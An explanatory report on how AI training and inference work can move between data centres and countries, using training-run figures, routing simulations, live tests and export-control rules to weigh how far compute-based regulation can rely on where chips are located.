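# How easily AI training and inference jobs move between jurisdictions, and what that means for compute governance

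## What it means to move an AI job, and what compute rules attach to

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres. Neither the company that builds a model nor the person who uses it needs to be near those chips. A developer in San Francisco can train on machines in Texas, and a user in Nairobi may get answers computed in Frankfurt. Governments have begun to regulate AI through its computing power, or compute, an approach called compute governance. Some rules put duties on any developer whose model took more than a set amount of compute to train. Others restrict who may buy the chips or rent time on them. Many of these rules rely on where the chips are located, so their effectiveness depends on how easily the work can move elsewhere.

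A *job* is one piece of computing work. A *training run* is a job that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce answers. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over a network, group their data centres into *regions* and sell each region as one location. A *jurisdiction* is the territory or set of persons to which a state's law applies.

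### One training run

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in detail. Beam is a language model with 501.3 billion parameters that anyone can download. In pretraining, the first stage, the model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) to predict text, which took 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips 21.9 days. Reflection counts six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that the largest run it knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 150 times as much.

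Before the run, Reflection copied the prepared text from cloud storage to a file system inside the cluster, close to the chips. But the links between the chips tie a run most tightly to one place. The chips divide the model and the text among themselves, and at every step they have to combine their results before any of them can continue. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a smaller cluster with 60 training machines, reports that one slow machine therefore stalls the whole job. Inside one of Beam's racks, each chip could exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with its neighbours, counting both directions. Between racks, the figure fell to 400 gigabits (0.05 terabytes) a second, and Reflection kept the most closely coupled parts of the model within a rack. Even this slower network could carry about 2.5 petabits a second across all 6,144 chips. To spread such a run over several cities,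 a developer would have to find a way for the chips to exchange far less data.

The run can be interrupted much more easily than it can be spread across distant sites. Reflection saved checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which work can resume, and the job recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median wait until the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the slow return to full speed. A run that can be stopped and restarted can in principle be restarted in another country, if the second site already has enough suitable chips, the power to run them, a copy of the training text and the latest checkpoint.

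Power is the condition that takes longest to meet, even for a developer with money. *Chase* (Sandor, Fu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million chip-hours and about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, counting only the chips at their rated draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about 1,037 megawatts for the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, compared with an average of 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego. A developer cannot expect to find that much spare capacity in whichever country has the most convenient law. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that power, cooling, latency and reliability all limit where computing can go.

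The later stages of training are less tightly coupled. Reflection spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, using roughly 10,500 chips. For every chip updating the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others were running it to generate attempts, so about 80 to 84 percent of the chips were doing inference. The sandboxes, disposable computers in which the model tried out its code, were in more than 20 clusters belonging to two cloud companies across four regions. A modern training run therefore includes one tightly coupled job and a good deal of other work that can be moved.

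### One chat request

A question typed into a chatbot passes through fewer hands. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, divide its path into three stations. The user's device sends the request to a service node, usually nearby, which admits it and chooses where to send it. The model runs at a compute node, possibly on another continent, and the answer returns the way the question came. The total delay is

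delay = (device to service node) + m × (service node to compute node) + queue + computing time

where m is the number of rounds between service node and compute node. A simple question needs one round, and an assistant that keeps calling on outside tools needs several. The term multiplied by m is the one that distance mainly affects.

A request can go to any site that keeps the total delay within its latency budget, the longest delay that a user will accept or a service contract allows. Luo and Yang assume budgets of 100 to 300 milliseconds for interactive chat and coding assistants, 500 to 1,500 milliseconds for ordinary online questions, 5 to 60 seconds for agents working in the background, and minutes to hours for batch inference, such as summarising an archive overnight. These figures are modelling assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how widely latency budgets can vary.

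Where they lack measurements, Luo and Yang estimate the network delay as 20 milliseconds plus one for every 200 kilometres between the service node and the compute node. At 6,000 kilometres, that gives 50 milliseconds a round. Their rule counts the distance once, but a question and its answer have to cross it twice, so 80 is closer. Two such rounds would use up more than half of even the most generous latency budget for interactive chat. They would matter little for an ordinary question, and a background agent that makes ten rounds would use 800 milliseconds of a budget of at least 5,000.

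The compute node must already hold the model's weights (its trained parameters). At eight bits each, Beam's weights take up about half a terabyte, a small file for a data centre, and one copy can serve any number of users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training takes thousands. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) calls the transfer of a finished model across jurisdictions trivial. That is fair for the file, but not always for the chips needed to run the model at scale.

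Long conversations are harder to move between sites than one-off questions, which have no earlier turns to carry over. While a model answers, the chips build up a KV cache, the stored intermediate results of the conversation so far. If the next message goes to another site, that site must recompute them. Luo and Yang count this as one of four frictions, along with the transfer of any other session state, the egress charge that a cloud company takes for data leaving a region, and the cost of copying the model or its reference documents. Reflection's engineers avoided the cache problem in reinforcement learning by keeping each attempt on the same chip from one turn to the next.

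### Four kinds of move

People say AI work "moves" when any of four things happens, and a rule that works for one may fail for another. Suppose a developer has its headquarters in country A, rents chips in country B from an operator headquartered in country C, and sells its model in country D. Such arrangements are realistic because some developers mostly rent their computing, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has to estimate what developers use separately from what they own.

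| Move | What goes elsewhere | What can stay put | Trigger that it may defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the job | The computation, with its data and weights | Chips, company, customers | The country where the job runs |
| Splitting the job | Parts of the computation | Chips, company, customers | The amount of computing at one site or with one provider |
| Shipping the chips | Hardware | Company, customers | The country where the chips sit |
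| Re-homing the company | Headquarters or parent firm | Chips, jobs, customers | The nationality of the firm |

A trigger is the fact that brings someone under a rule. Sending the job to another jurisdiction is the cheapest way to change a trigger, and it gives customs officers no shipment to inspect. For this reason, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on chips, issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop circumvention through data centres in third countries and to bring remote use into line with the controls on physical shipment.

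Training runs are technically harder to split, but developers may have non-legal reasons to do it. Epoch AI notes that if runs cannot keep getting longer, developers could spread them over more clusters. A rule that counts only the computing in one building would then cover less of each run's computing. This would have happened under a 2023 US order, since lapsed, whose reporting requirement for large clusters applied only to those in a single data centre.

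Re-homing the company is a legal change that doesn't require moving any servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new US rule depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Under such a rule, a Chinese developer renting controlled chips would gain nothing by renting the same chips in another country and would need a different parent instead.

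These triggers rest on two principles of international law, which Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. The territorial principle gives a state authority over conduct within its borders or with substantial effects there, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own people and companies wherever they act. In the example above, countries A, B and C could all claim authority over the same job. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. The 48% figure is rough because it includes planned projects, uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and leaves over a third of the value with no identified operator. Even so, a job can leave the United States and remain within reach of US law. Richardson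 and colleagues add that a claim to authority does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement, agreements between states and whether the company cooperates.

None of the four moves changes where the customers are, and the EU's AI Act relies on this. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital that extends the law to providers in other countries when they intend the system's output for use in the Union, and that gives preventing circumvention as a reason.

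### Why governments regulate through compute

The standard case for compute as a regulatory handle comes from Sastry and colleagues. AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, and the first two are easy to copy. A published algorithm costs nothing to share and nobody can call it back. Chips are physical objects, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's. From this they draw four properties:

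- Large AI clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power.
- Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can cut a user off.
- Computing is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and operations.
- The supply chain is concentrated. In early 2024 one firm, TSMC, made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

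Compute also tracks capability, at least loosely. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and larger training runs had reliably produced better models. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do, that better algorithms change this relationship over time, and that some dangerous specialised models need little compute. They also argue for acting during training, because copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere on modest hardware.

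There is some reason to doubt how detectable compute is. Epoch AI locates large sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find. A cluster the size of Beam's would draw about 8 megawatts at the roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip that Sastry and colleagues assume for an older Nvidia model. Even at twice that power, it would be far smaller than the sites Epoch AI can reliably find. Satellite images also don't show which jobs a data centre is running. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access would have to report those, and that training spread over many sites could weaken detection further. The four properties belong to chips and buildings, so a rule about jobs can rely on them only if a person or device monitors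 what the chips are doing.

Governments have four main instruments for this:

- A compute threshold places legal duties on a model or its developer once training passes a set number of FLOP, which serves, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts it, as a proxy for capabilities and risks.
- Developer reporting obliges companies to notify a government of large training runs, so that officials need not wait for the public announcement.
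- Provider rules make the firms that rent out chips identify their customers, keep records or refuse service, roles that *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sums up as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.
- On-chip controls build into the hardware a function that reports or limits where or how someone uses it, though Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that policy tends to assume such functions are feasible without showing it.

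### Ability and incentive

Most of the direct evidence on moving AI work comes from engineers who wanted cheaper or cleaner electricity and were not concerned with law. It is still relevant to law because it shows which jobs people will move for a small benefit.

Moving a job to cheaper electricity saves little. Sandor and colleagues calculate that each 100 euros per megawatt-hour of price difference would have saved 2.16 million euros on the Llama 3.1 405B run. If a chip-hour rents for two euros, an illustrative figure, the run's 30.84 million chip-hours cost about 62 million euros, and the saving is 3.5%. The price gap also shifts. The cheapest of four European regions changed 31 times in one week of May 2025.

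Luo and Yang's break-even condition says that a job should move only if the remote site is feasible and costs less once every friction is counted. Adding law to it takes one more term. Let G be the gain from better electricity, M the cost of moving, and R the burden of a rule that the move would escape. Moving pays when

G + R > M

The electricity studies cover the case where R is zero. If a job moves anyway, M must be smaller than even a small G, and a rule that the move would escape only adds to the reasons to go. If a job stays put, the study shows only that M exceeds G, and a large enough R could still shift it. Simulations can also overstate how easily jobs move, by assuming spare chips that nobody has. Luo and Yang treat law as a yes-or-no filter on which sites a job may use, so their model can't represent a developer that picks a site because of its law.

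R can be very large. For a developer that export controls bar from buying advanced chips at home, R is the whole value of the model it can train only by renting those chips abroad. R can also be zero, when a rule applies to a firm because of its nationality or market, wherever the job runs. The firm then has no legal reason to move the job, however easy moving it is. OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight was a claim about R, and it concerned companies as much as jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the warning's premise that safety oversight slows developers badly. Experiments on moving jobs cannot settle that dispute because they measure M, not R.

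Luo and Yang's measure of mobility, the relocatable share, doesn't distinguish moves within a country from moves across borders. It is the energy used by jobs that run outside their default site, divided by the energy used by all jobs. A move from Virginia to Oregon counts in full. That move covers more than 3,000 kilometres, but the job remains under US federal law, so only state rules could be affected. Frankfurt and London, two other sites in their simulation, are much closer together but have had different law since Britain left the EU. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions worldwide, of which 132 had AI accelerators, in only 33 countries. That averages four such regions per country, so an operator can often move a job without crossing a border.

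## Simulations of shifting work for cheaper or cleaner power

An operator with data centres in several regions could in principle send each job wherever power is cheapest or cleanest at that moment, since the price and source of power vary by place and by hour. Researchers have been estimating the gain since at least 2009, mostly by simulation because few of them can run experiments on data centres around the world.

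### How researchers build these studies

*Cutting the Electric Bill for Internet-Scale Systems* (Qureshi, Weber and colleagues, 2009) presents one of the early simulations, and most later ones have the same parts.

The simulation used 24 days of traffic in 25 cities from Akamai, a company that delivers web content from servers close to users. The researchers dropped seven cities for lack of electricity market data and grouped the other 18 into nine clusters, estimating each cluster's capacity from the traffic it had handled. They used hourly wholesale electricity prices at 29 places in the United States from January 2006 to March 2009. They had no measurements of network delay, so they used the distance between user and server instead. Each hour, the simulation sent a user's requests to the cluster with the cheapest electricity within a set distance, ignoring price differences below $5 per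 megawatt-hour. Once that cluster was nearly full, the overflow went elsewhere.

Qureshi and colleagues compared the electricity bill under this rule with the bill under Akamai's own routing. The rule would have saved up to 40% if idle servers drew no power. With Google's servers of the time, which drew about 65% of their peak power when idle, it saved about 5%, because moving work off a machine that keeps drawing power saves little. Carriers charged for bandwidth based on something close to peak traffic, and when Qureshi and colleagues barred the rule from raising any cluster's peak traffic, savings could fall to about a third of those levels. The study covered only one country, so no job changed national jurisdiction.

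Later researchers simulated AI requests instead of web pages, and many used carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour on a given grid, instead of price. The simulated workloads are still a weak point. *Shaved Ice* (2025), a study of how cloud customers commit to capacity, notes that public records of cloud use do not include how long each job could have waited. Researchers therefore have to assume a waiting time.

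### The break-even condition

Luo and Yang state the condition for a worthwhile move as a comparison between two sites. In its simplest form, a job should move to a remote site if

remote electricity cost + delay penalty + migration cost < local electricity cost

The electricity cost is the energy the chips use, times the site's overhead for cooling and the like, times the local price. The delay penalty rises with network distance, even for a job that meets its latency budget. The migration cost is the sum of the four frictions described earlier. A site enters the comparison only if the delay fits the budget, the system can run the job there, and the law allows it.

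Luo and Yang's full version adds carbon emissions to both sides. It divides each term by a reference value and weights them all equally, so the result is a score rather than a sum of money. Under this rule, a job can go to a site with slightly more expensive power if that power is much cleaner.

Guo and Su (2025), in *The effect of the network in cutting carbon for geo-shifted workloads*, give an example in which moving a job's data emits more carbon than the move saves. A job in Virginia needs ten hours on one processor core and has 500 gigabytes of input and output. At 5 watts per core it uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours, which emits 20 grams of carbon dioxide on Virginia's grid, at about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. At a site in the Pacific Northwest with power at about 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, the computation would emit only 5 grams. But the routers and cables that carry the data emit about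 100 grams, so the move makes total emissions more than five times as high.

If the job did ten times as much computation on the same data, moving it would reduce its emissions from about 200 grams in Virginia to about 180 in Sweden, including the transfer. Guo and Su show that for a given route and pair of sites, the migration overhead is proportional to the data a job carries divided by the energy it uses. The overhead was at most about 10% of the job's own emissions for compiling software, but about 100% for resizing video, so moving the video job would not reduce emissions.

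AI training is at the far end of this scale. Their example carries 10,000 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour. Reflection's Beam run read 23.8 trillion tokens, which at about four bytes each come to roughly 100 terabytes. If each of its 6,144 chips drew 1.3 kilowatts, the figure that Sastry and colleagues use, 21.9 days of pretraining took about 4.2 million kilowatt-hours. That is about 0.024 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, some 400,000 times less than in the example. At Guo and Su's rate for the route out of Virginia, sending the text across the country would emit about 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The training itself would emit about 1,700 tonnes in Virginia and about 420 at the cleaner site. Even if the transfer estimate were too low by a factor of a hundred, it would make no difference. (It may well be too high, since Guo and Su had to use power figures for routers that are more than ten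 years old.)

This calculation applies to moving a whole run, not to splitting one between distant sites. Text inference also requires moving little data, because a question and its answer take up a few kilobytes. Delay and cached state are mainly what limit where it can run.

### Ten regions and four kinds of inference

Luo and Yang simulated a week of inference requests across ten regions (Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt, London, Singapore, Tokyo, Dubai, Sydney, Beijing and São Paulo). They used network delays and egress charges from Microsoft Azure where they could, and multiplied the delays by 1.4 to allow for poor routing. They based electricity prices partly on market data, but assumed the carbon series, the capacity of each region and the mix of requests. They set capacities low enough that no region could take all the work. They describe the results as illustrative, not as forecasts.

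With the latency budgets given earlier, loosened by half, the four classes of request sorted themselves sharply:

- Interactive chat and coding assistants stayed at the local site 98.6% of the time, and the remaining 1.4% went to a regional hub.
- Ordinary online questions stayed local 77.7% of the time. Another 9.1% went to regional hubs and 13.2% to distant sites that the rule chose for their energy.
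- Background agents went to those energy-favourable sites 68.7% of the time.
- Offline batch work went there 79.1% of the time.

Loosening all the latency budgets together raised the relocatable share from about 23% to just above 51%. The saving on electricity stayed at around 8 to 10% over tight and moderate budgets. Luo and Yang explain that the best remote options come within reach early, and that later ones are further away and carry more friction.

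The effect of friction follows the same pattern.

| Case | Relocatable share | Saving on electricity cost | Cut in carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing on price alone | 50.8% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Egress charges | 43.6% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Egress charges, lost state and cache | 37.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| High-friction scenario | 28.9% | 7.8% | 5.9% |

The top row comes from a different routing rule, which considers only price, so comparing it with the other rows doesn't isolate the effect of friction. The fall from 43.6% to 28.9% is a better measure of that effect.

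The comparison between the top row and the third is the most useful for compute governance. From the top row to the third, about 13 points of demand move back home, and the operator loses only 0.8 points of saving. Moving those 13 points away from home had saved about 0.06 points of the bill each, compared with an average of about 0.2 for all relocated demand in the top row. Location therefore makes little difference to the electricity bill for a large part of the demand that can move, so a small extra incentive, such as a slightly lighter legal duty at one site, could be enough to determine where it runs.

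Most of the movement in this simulation crosses a border. Luo and Yang list the eight largest flows, as shares of the whole workload:

| Flow | Share of workload | Crosses a national border? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia to Oregon | 5.91% | No |
| Oregon to Virginia | 3.07% | No |
| Frankfurt to London | 2.39% | Yes |
| Singapore to Dubai | 2.02% | Yes |
| Virginia to São Paulo | 1.97% | Yes |
| London to Virginia | 1.70% | Yes |
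| Singapore to Sydney | 1.57% | Yes |
| Tokyo to Sydney | 1.56% | Yes |

The two flows inside the United States add up to 8.98 points, and the six across borders to 11.21. The eight together account for about 20 of the roughly 38 points that moved. Any other pair among the ten regions lies in two different countries, so the rest of the movement must cross borders as well. That would put nearly 29 of the 38 points, about three quarters, in a new jurisdiction. (This is rough, because the relocatable share is weighted by energy and the flows may not be.)

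The three-quarters figure is probably too high for a real cloud company. Luo and Yang gave the United States two sites and every other country one, so any job leaving Frankfurt or Tokyo had to leave the country. The ITPro count implies about four AI-capable regions per country, so an operator could often get part of the benefit by moving jobs domestically, except in small countries with a uniform electricity price.

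These results also leave out the legal test in the break-even condition. Luo and Yang define the test in their equations but list it as a future extension, so in their simulation a Frankfurt request can run in London whatever personal data it contains. They say that data-residency rules for finance, health care and government would remove some of the most attractive sites.

### How long a chat user will wait

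The 98.6% figure, which suggests that a government need not worry about interactive AI services leaving its territory, depends almost entirely on the latency budget, and a newer study uses a very different one.

Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, simulated 16 data centres in northern Europe, the eastern United States, Asia and South America, with 512 Nvidia A100 chips in all. They modelled how a serving system groups requests into batches, queues some of them and slows down as it fills, whereas Luo and Yang treated computing time as a simple quantity. They calibrated the model on real chips. When they replayed more than 40,000 requests that real machines had served, the simulated energy use was within 2.5% of the measured value.

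Their latency targets come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, which allows two seconds for the first word fragment of an answer. They raised this to three seconds to leave room for forwarding between regions. Later fragments had to arrive every 100 milliseconds on average, or every 200 for the largest model. A round trip between their regions takes 85 to 280 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time allowed for the first fragment, and distance doesn't slow the answer once it starts to stream.

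With those targets, interactive requests can cross oceans. The best routing rule missed the latency targets for 3% of requests on average, and cut carbon by up to 60% compared with round-robin routing, which sends requests to each data centre in turn, regardless of carbon. Cruder rules did much worse. One sent every request to the cleanest data centre that seemed able to meet the targets, and missed them for up to 55% of requests because the cleanest sites filled up and slowed down.

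The two studies disagree about whether chat can move mainly because Luo and Yang assume a user needs the reply in 300 milliseconds, while Topcu and colleagues allow three seconds for the first word. The longer allowance is more realistic for ordinary chat, since a long answer takes many seconds to write anyway. Voice assistants and code completion are closer to Luo and Yang's assumption, because people notice much shorter pauses when using them. Topcu and colleagues tested only single questions and left longer sessions to future work. Longer sessions favour staying put, because the earlier conversation has to be carried along.

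The 60% figure is also the gain over a baseline that ignores carbon altogether, and it does not measure how much work left its home region.

### Idle machines

All of these savings depend on spare capacity where the work is sent. In Topcu and colleagues' simulation, the best rule cut carbon by 54 to 60% at low load. At high load, the largest savings under any rule fell to between 32 and 38%, because the cleaner data centres had filled up. For the two smaller models, the rules that performed best under high load also missed the latency targets for as many as 12.5% of requests, compared with an average of 3%. Even the high load was fairly light. It began when batches under round-robin routing were 40% full, and the serving systems for one of the smaller models were still idle a third of the time under the best rule.

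Savings also depended on how much the grids differed. Topcu and colleagues compared hours from 2021 to 2024 when the 16 grids were most alike with hours when they differed most. For one model at high load, the saving was 13% in the first group and 39% in the second.

*On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues, 2023) had already estimated how much emissions cuts depend on idle capacity, using carbon data for 123 regions. If every job could go to the cleanest grid, emissions would fall by 96%. If half of the capacity in each region were idle, they would fall by 52%. With no idle capacity they would not fall at all, since nothing can move into a full data centre. The paper also found that moving a job once to a clean region and leaving it there captured nearly all of the gain. Operators trying to cut emissions therefore have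 little reason to keep moving jobs and more reason to settle on a few clean regions, which resembles a decision about where to build.

In *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*, Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues simulated what happens when many customers follow the same signal at once. Eight American regions with equal demand each sent their requests to the cleanest site within a latency limit. As the researchers relaxed the limit, peak demand at some sites rose to eight times its normal level, meaning that at some hour one region was receiving every request. They note that data centres typically run at 40 to 60% of capacity. Such a site could handle perhaps twice its usual work, so it would have to turn away most of the requests in an eightfold surge.

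Idle capacity abroad therefore limits how much AI work can leave a jurisdiction suddenly. Even if the files are small, a jurisdiction cannot lose half of its AI work overnight unless enough chips are idle elsewhere. This limit rises as companies build more capacity abroad.

### How much money is at stake

A saving of 10% on electricity sounds like a good reason to move, until one looks at how little of the cost of AI computing is electricity. The share is

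(power per chip × price of electricity) ÷ hourly price of the chip

Topcu and colleagues break down the power use of an A100. The chip draws up to 400 watts, and the other components of an eight-chip server draw another 300 watts, or 37.5 per chip. Cooling and other overheads add 10%, which brings the total to 0.48 kilowatts per chip. For a more powerful chip, the table below uses Sastry and colleagues' figure of 1.3 kilowatts. The electricity and chip prices in the table are assumptions, and the last two rows show how much the result changes if they are wrong.

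| Chip | Electricity price per kWh | Chip price per hour | Electricity per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 0.48 kW | $0.08 | $1 | 3.8 cents | 4% |
| Newer chip, 1.3 kW | $0.08 | $2 | 10.4 cents | 5% |
| Newer chip, expensive power | $0.15 | $2 | 19.5 cents | 10% |
| Newer chip, chips scarce | $0.08 | $4 | 10.4 cents | 3% |

Electricity is between 3 and 10% of the cost of a chip-hour. If the operator in the second row cut its electricity bill by 10.7%, the largest saving in Luo and Yang's table, it would save 1.1 cents on a two-dollar hour, or about 0.6%. For 10,000 chips running all year, that is roughly one million dollars out of 175 million. That might be worth an engineering team's effort, but it would hardly persuade a company to take on legal trouble, and a single egress charge could cancel the saving. Luo and Yang warn that for some cloud deployments, egress charges would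 easily exceed the electricity margin.

Cleaner power is worth a similar amount. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, powering the same chip emits about 520 grams an hour. At a carbon price of $80 a tonne, again an assumed figure, the 60% cut in Topcu and colleagues' best case would save the operator 2.5 cents an hour, a little over 1% of the chip's hourly price. An operator that pays no carbon price gets only the reputational benefit.

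Even free electricity would cut the cost in the second row by just 5%, so a rule that made chip time 6% more expensive in one country would give a developer more reason to leave than free power abroad would. In the inequality G + R > M, G is around one percent in the electricity studies, and a fairly ordinary compliance cost could be larger than that.

A company that owns its chips has already paid for them, so if it has idle chips in two regions, electricity is the only cost it can still change, and it makes sense to run work where power is cheaper. But no company would buy spare chips for this purpose, because under the assumptions above an idle chip costs two dollars an hour and could save at most ten cents by being available. Companies will therefore shift work for cheaper power onto machines that are idle for some other reason, typically because it is night where their usual customers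 live. The same arithmetic means that a developer short of chips would accept expensive power to get them, and scarcity of chips and powered sites probably decides more locations than the price of electricity does.

### Contracts and law

Qureshi and colleagues assumed that an operator's electricity bill follows the hourly wholesale price, but acknowledged that most contracts of the time did not work that way. Many companies rent space in someone else's data centre and pay for each rack's maximum power draw, so they save nothing by moving work elsewhere when power is expensive. The researchers thought operators could renegotiate some of these terms, and pointed to tariffs in the American Midwest that already followed the hourly market.

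Contracts for computers can also discourage moving work between sites. A cloud customer that has committed to a certain capacity for a year or more pays for it whether or not it uses it. *Shaved Ice* finds that such a customer gains much more from moving its own demand from peak hours to quiet ones than data-centre operators gain from shifting work to save electricity, which is a reason to reschedule jobs rather than relocate them. Large electricity users may also owe a monthly charge for their highest peak in demand. Hanafy and colleagues report that this charge can reach 40% of the total monthly energy cost, so a site that takes in work from many other sites during an hour of clean power could end the month with a larger bill.

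Hanafy and colleagues examined the effect of law more fully than Luo and Yang did, by running their simulation both with and without a geographic limit. They used delays between 32 Google data-centre regions and sent each request to the cleanest region it was allowed to reach. When American requests had to stay in the United States, emissions fell by up to 43%, with 32 milliseconds of extra delay. When European requests had to stay in Europe, emissions fell by up to 63%, with 17 milliseconds of extra delay. Without the limit, the reductions for both groups came close to 100%, as requests went to Quebec and Ontario, where hydroelectric and nuclear power keep emissions very low.

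This is the closest any of these studies comes to estimating the effect of a border rule. For American requests, the rule would eliminate more than half of the possible carbon saving but barely change the monetary cost, because Hanafy and colleagues assumed the same chip and energy prices everywhere. Their European limit is also looser than any actual law. The ten European starting points include Britain and Switzerland, so a request could leave the EU and still count as staying in Europe.

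In all of these simulations, the researchers set the cost of moving, M, themselves, using published delays, price lists and guesses about lost caches. A simulated job moves when M is low enough. An operator's real M also includes the engineers who keep the model running in two places, customer contracts that name a region, and lawyers. Live routing tests can measure some of this.

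## Live tests and commercial services that move inference between regions

In 2026, two teams moved language-model requests between working data centres and measured the effect. Both used real chips but artificial traffic, and both stayed inside the United States. Their tests measure the engineering part of M, the cost of moving, but not the legal work or customer contracts. Commercial services give some evidence on those, because cloud companies now sell inference that can run almost anywhere, and some charge extra for requests that must stay in one country.

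### Two tests on real chips

Bernhard and Yardimci (2026), in *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, ran the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two Nvidia A100 chips at two sites, one in Arizona, where solar power is plentiful, and one in northern Virginia. For about 48 hours, a traffic generator started five exchanges a second, many of them with several turns, for a total of about 1.96 million requests. The researchers chose this load to saturate the chips.

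Their company's usual router gives each site a weight that depends on its queue, load and capacity. For the test, they multiplied that weight by

1 − w × c

where c is the carbon intensity of the site's grid on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets how much carbon counts. The intensity was a marginal figure, meaning the emissions of whichever power plant would respond to slightly higher demand. They assigned each request at random to one of five rules: an even split between the sites, the usual router (w = 0), or the router with w at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

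The usual router sent 56% of requests to Arizona, and the strongest carbon setting sent 63%. The router never failed to dispatch a request. Chip emissions were 1.45% lower than under the usual router. The 95th-percentile latency, the delay that 5% of requests exceeded, rose from 18.7 to 20.9 seconds.

Distance explains very little of that 2.2-second increase. By Luo and Yang's rule, a request and its answer would spend about 50 milliseconds in total travelling between the two sites. A longer queue in Arizona is the likelier cause, but Bernhard and Yardimci warn against attributing the increase to the carbon rule alone. The five rules shared the same two chips, so a queue that built up under one rule also slowed requests under the others. Bernhard and Yardimci are just as cautious about the emissions figure, which covers one pair of grids, one week and two cycles of day and night. They also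 left out cooling and the KV cache that a conversation loses when it changes site.

To estimate what a larger system might save, they replayed a year of grid data for 19 American regions. Simulated emissions fell by about 23% under a gentle rule like the one in the live test, and by about 51% under a rule that filled the cleanest sites first. About three fifths of the available reduction came from favouring the same clean grids all year. The rest came from following the grids hour by hour, which gives operators more reason to keep moving work than Sukprasert and colleagues found. But the replay assumes perfect knowledge of the grid, no network delay and no transfer costs. It also lets a single region take half of all traffic, about 9.5 times what it would get under an even split. That much capacity may not be available where power is cleanest. During the study, the researchers could not rent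 newer H100 chips in any of the Californian grid regions with the most surplus solar power.

In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) moved requests in response to a peak on the power grid. They ran 80 H100 chips at each of two Oracle data centres, in Virginia and Chicago, and capped the power of every Virginia chip for three hours during a winter peak on the grid there. The router chose sites by response time and had no instruction to move work, but when the Virginia chips slowed down, it sent about 10% of the traffic to Chicago. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word fragment of an answer. In Chicago the wait rose only briefly, until more chips came into use.

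A limit on the chips at one site can therefore push work to another without anyone deciding to move it. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (2021) similarly reports that when Google capped flexible work at a data centre more aggressively, some of it shifted "spontaneously" to other locations. A legal cap on chips in one country could have the same effect if an operator's router treats sites in several countries as one pool.

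### What a conversation leaves behind

When a conversation moves to another site, its KV cache stays behind, and the new site must recompute it. *Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of sending the next message to a site without that cache.

They measure energy relative to one token of fresh input. Reading a token of history from the cache costs 0.05 units, and writing a token of the answer costs 6. They took these ratios from the prices that model companies charge, and published measurements roughly agree. Suppose a user sends a message of 128 tokens and gets an answer of 256, after a conversation of 4,096 tokens. The energy needed is:

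- At the site with the cache: 128 + (0.05 × 4,096) + (6 × 256) = about 1,869 units.
- At any other site: 128 + 4,096 + (6 × 256) = 5,760 units.

Moving triples the energy for that turn, so it reduces emissions only if the new site's grid is more than 68% cleaner per kilowatt-hour (1 − 1,869 ÷ 5,760). By the same calculation, the grid must be more than 36% cleaner for a conversation of 1,024 tokens and more than 79% cleaner for one of 8,192 tokens.

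In ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 40.3% of queries included at least 4,000 tokens of history. Recomputing a history of more than 8,000 tokens raised a query's emissions by a median of 632%. Recomputation could also delay the start of the answer by up to 2.5 seconds, far more than the delay from sending data across an ocean.

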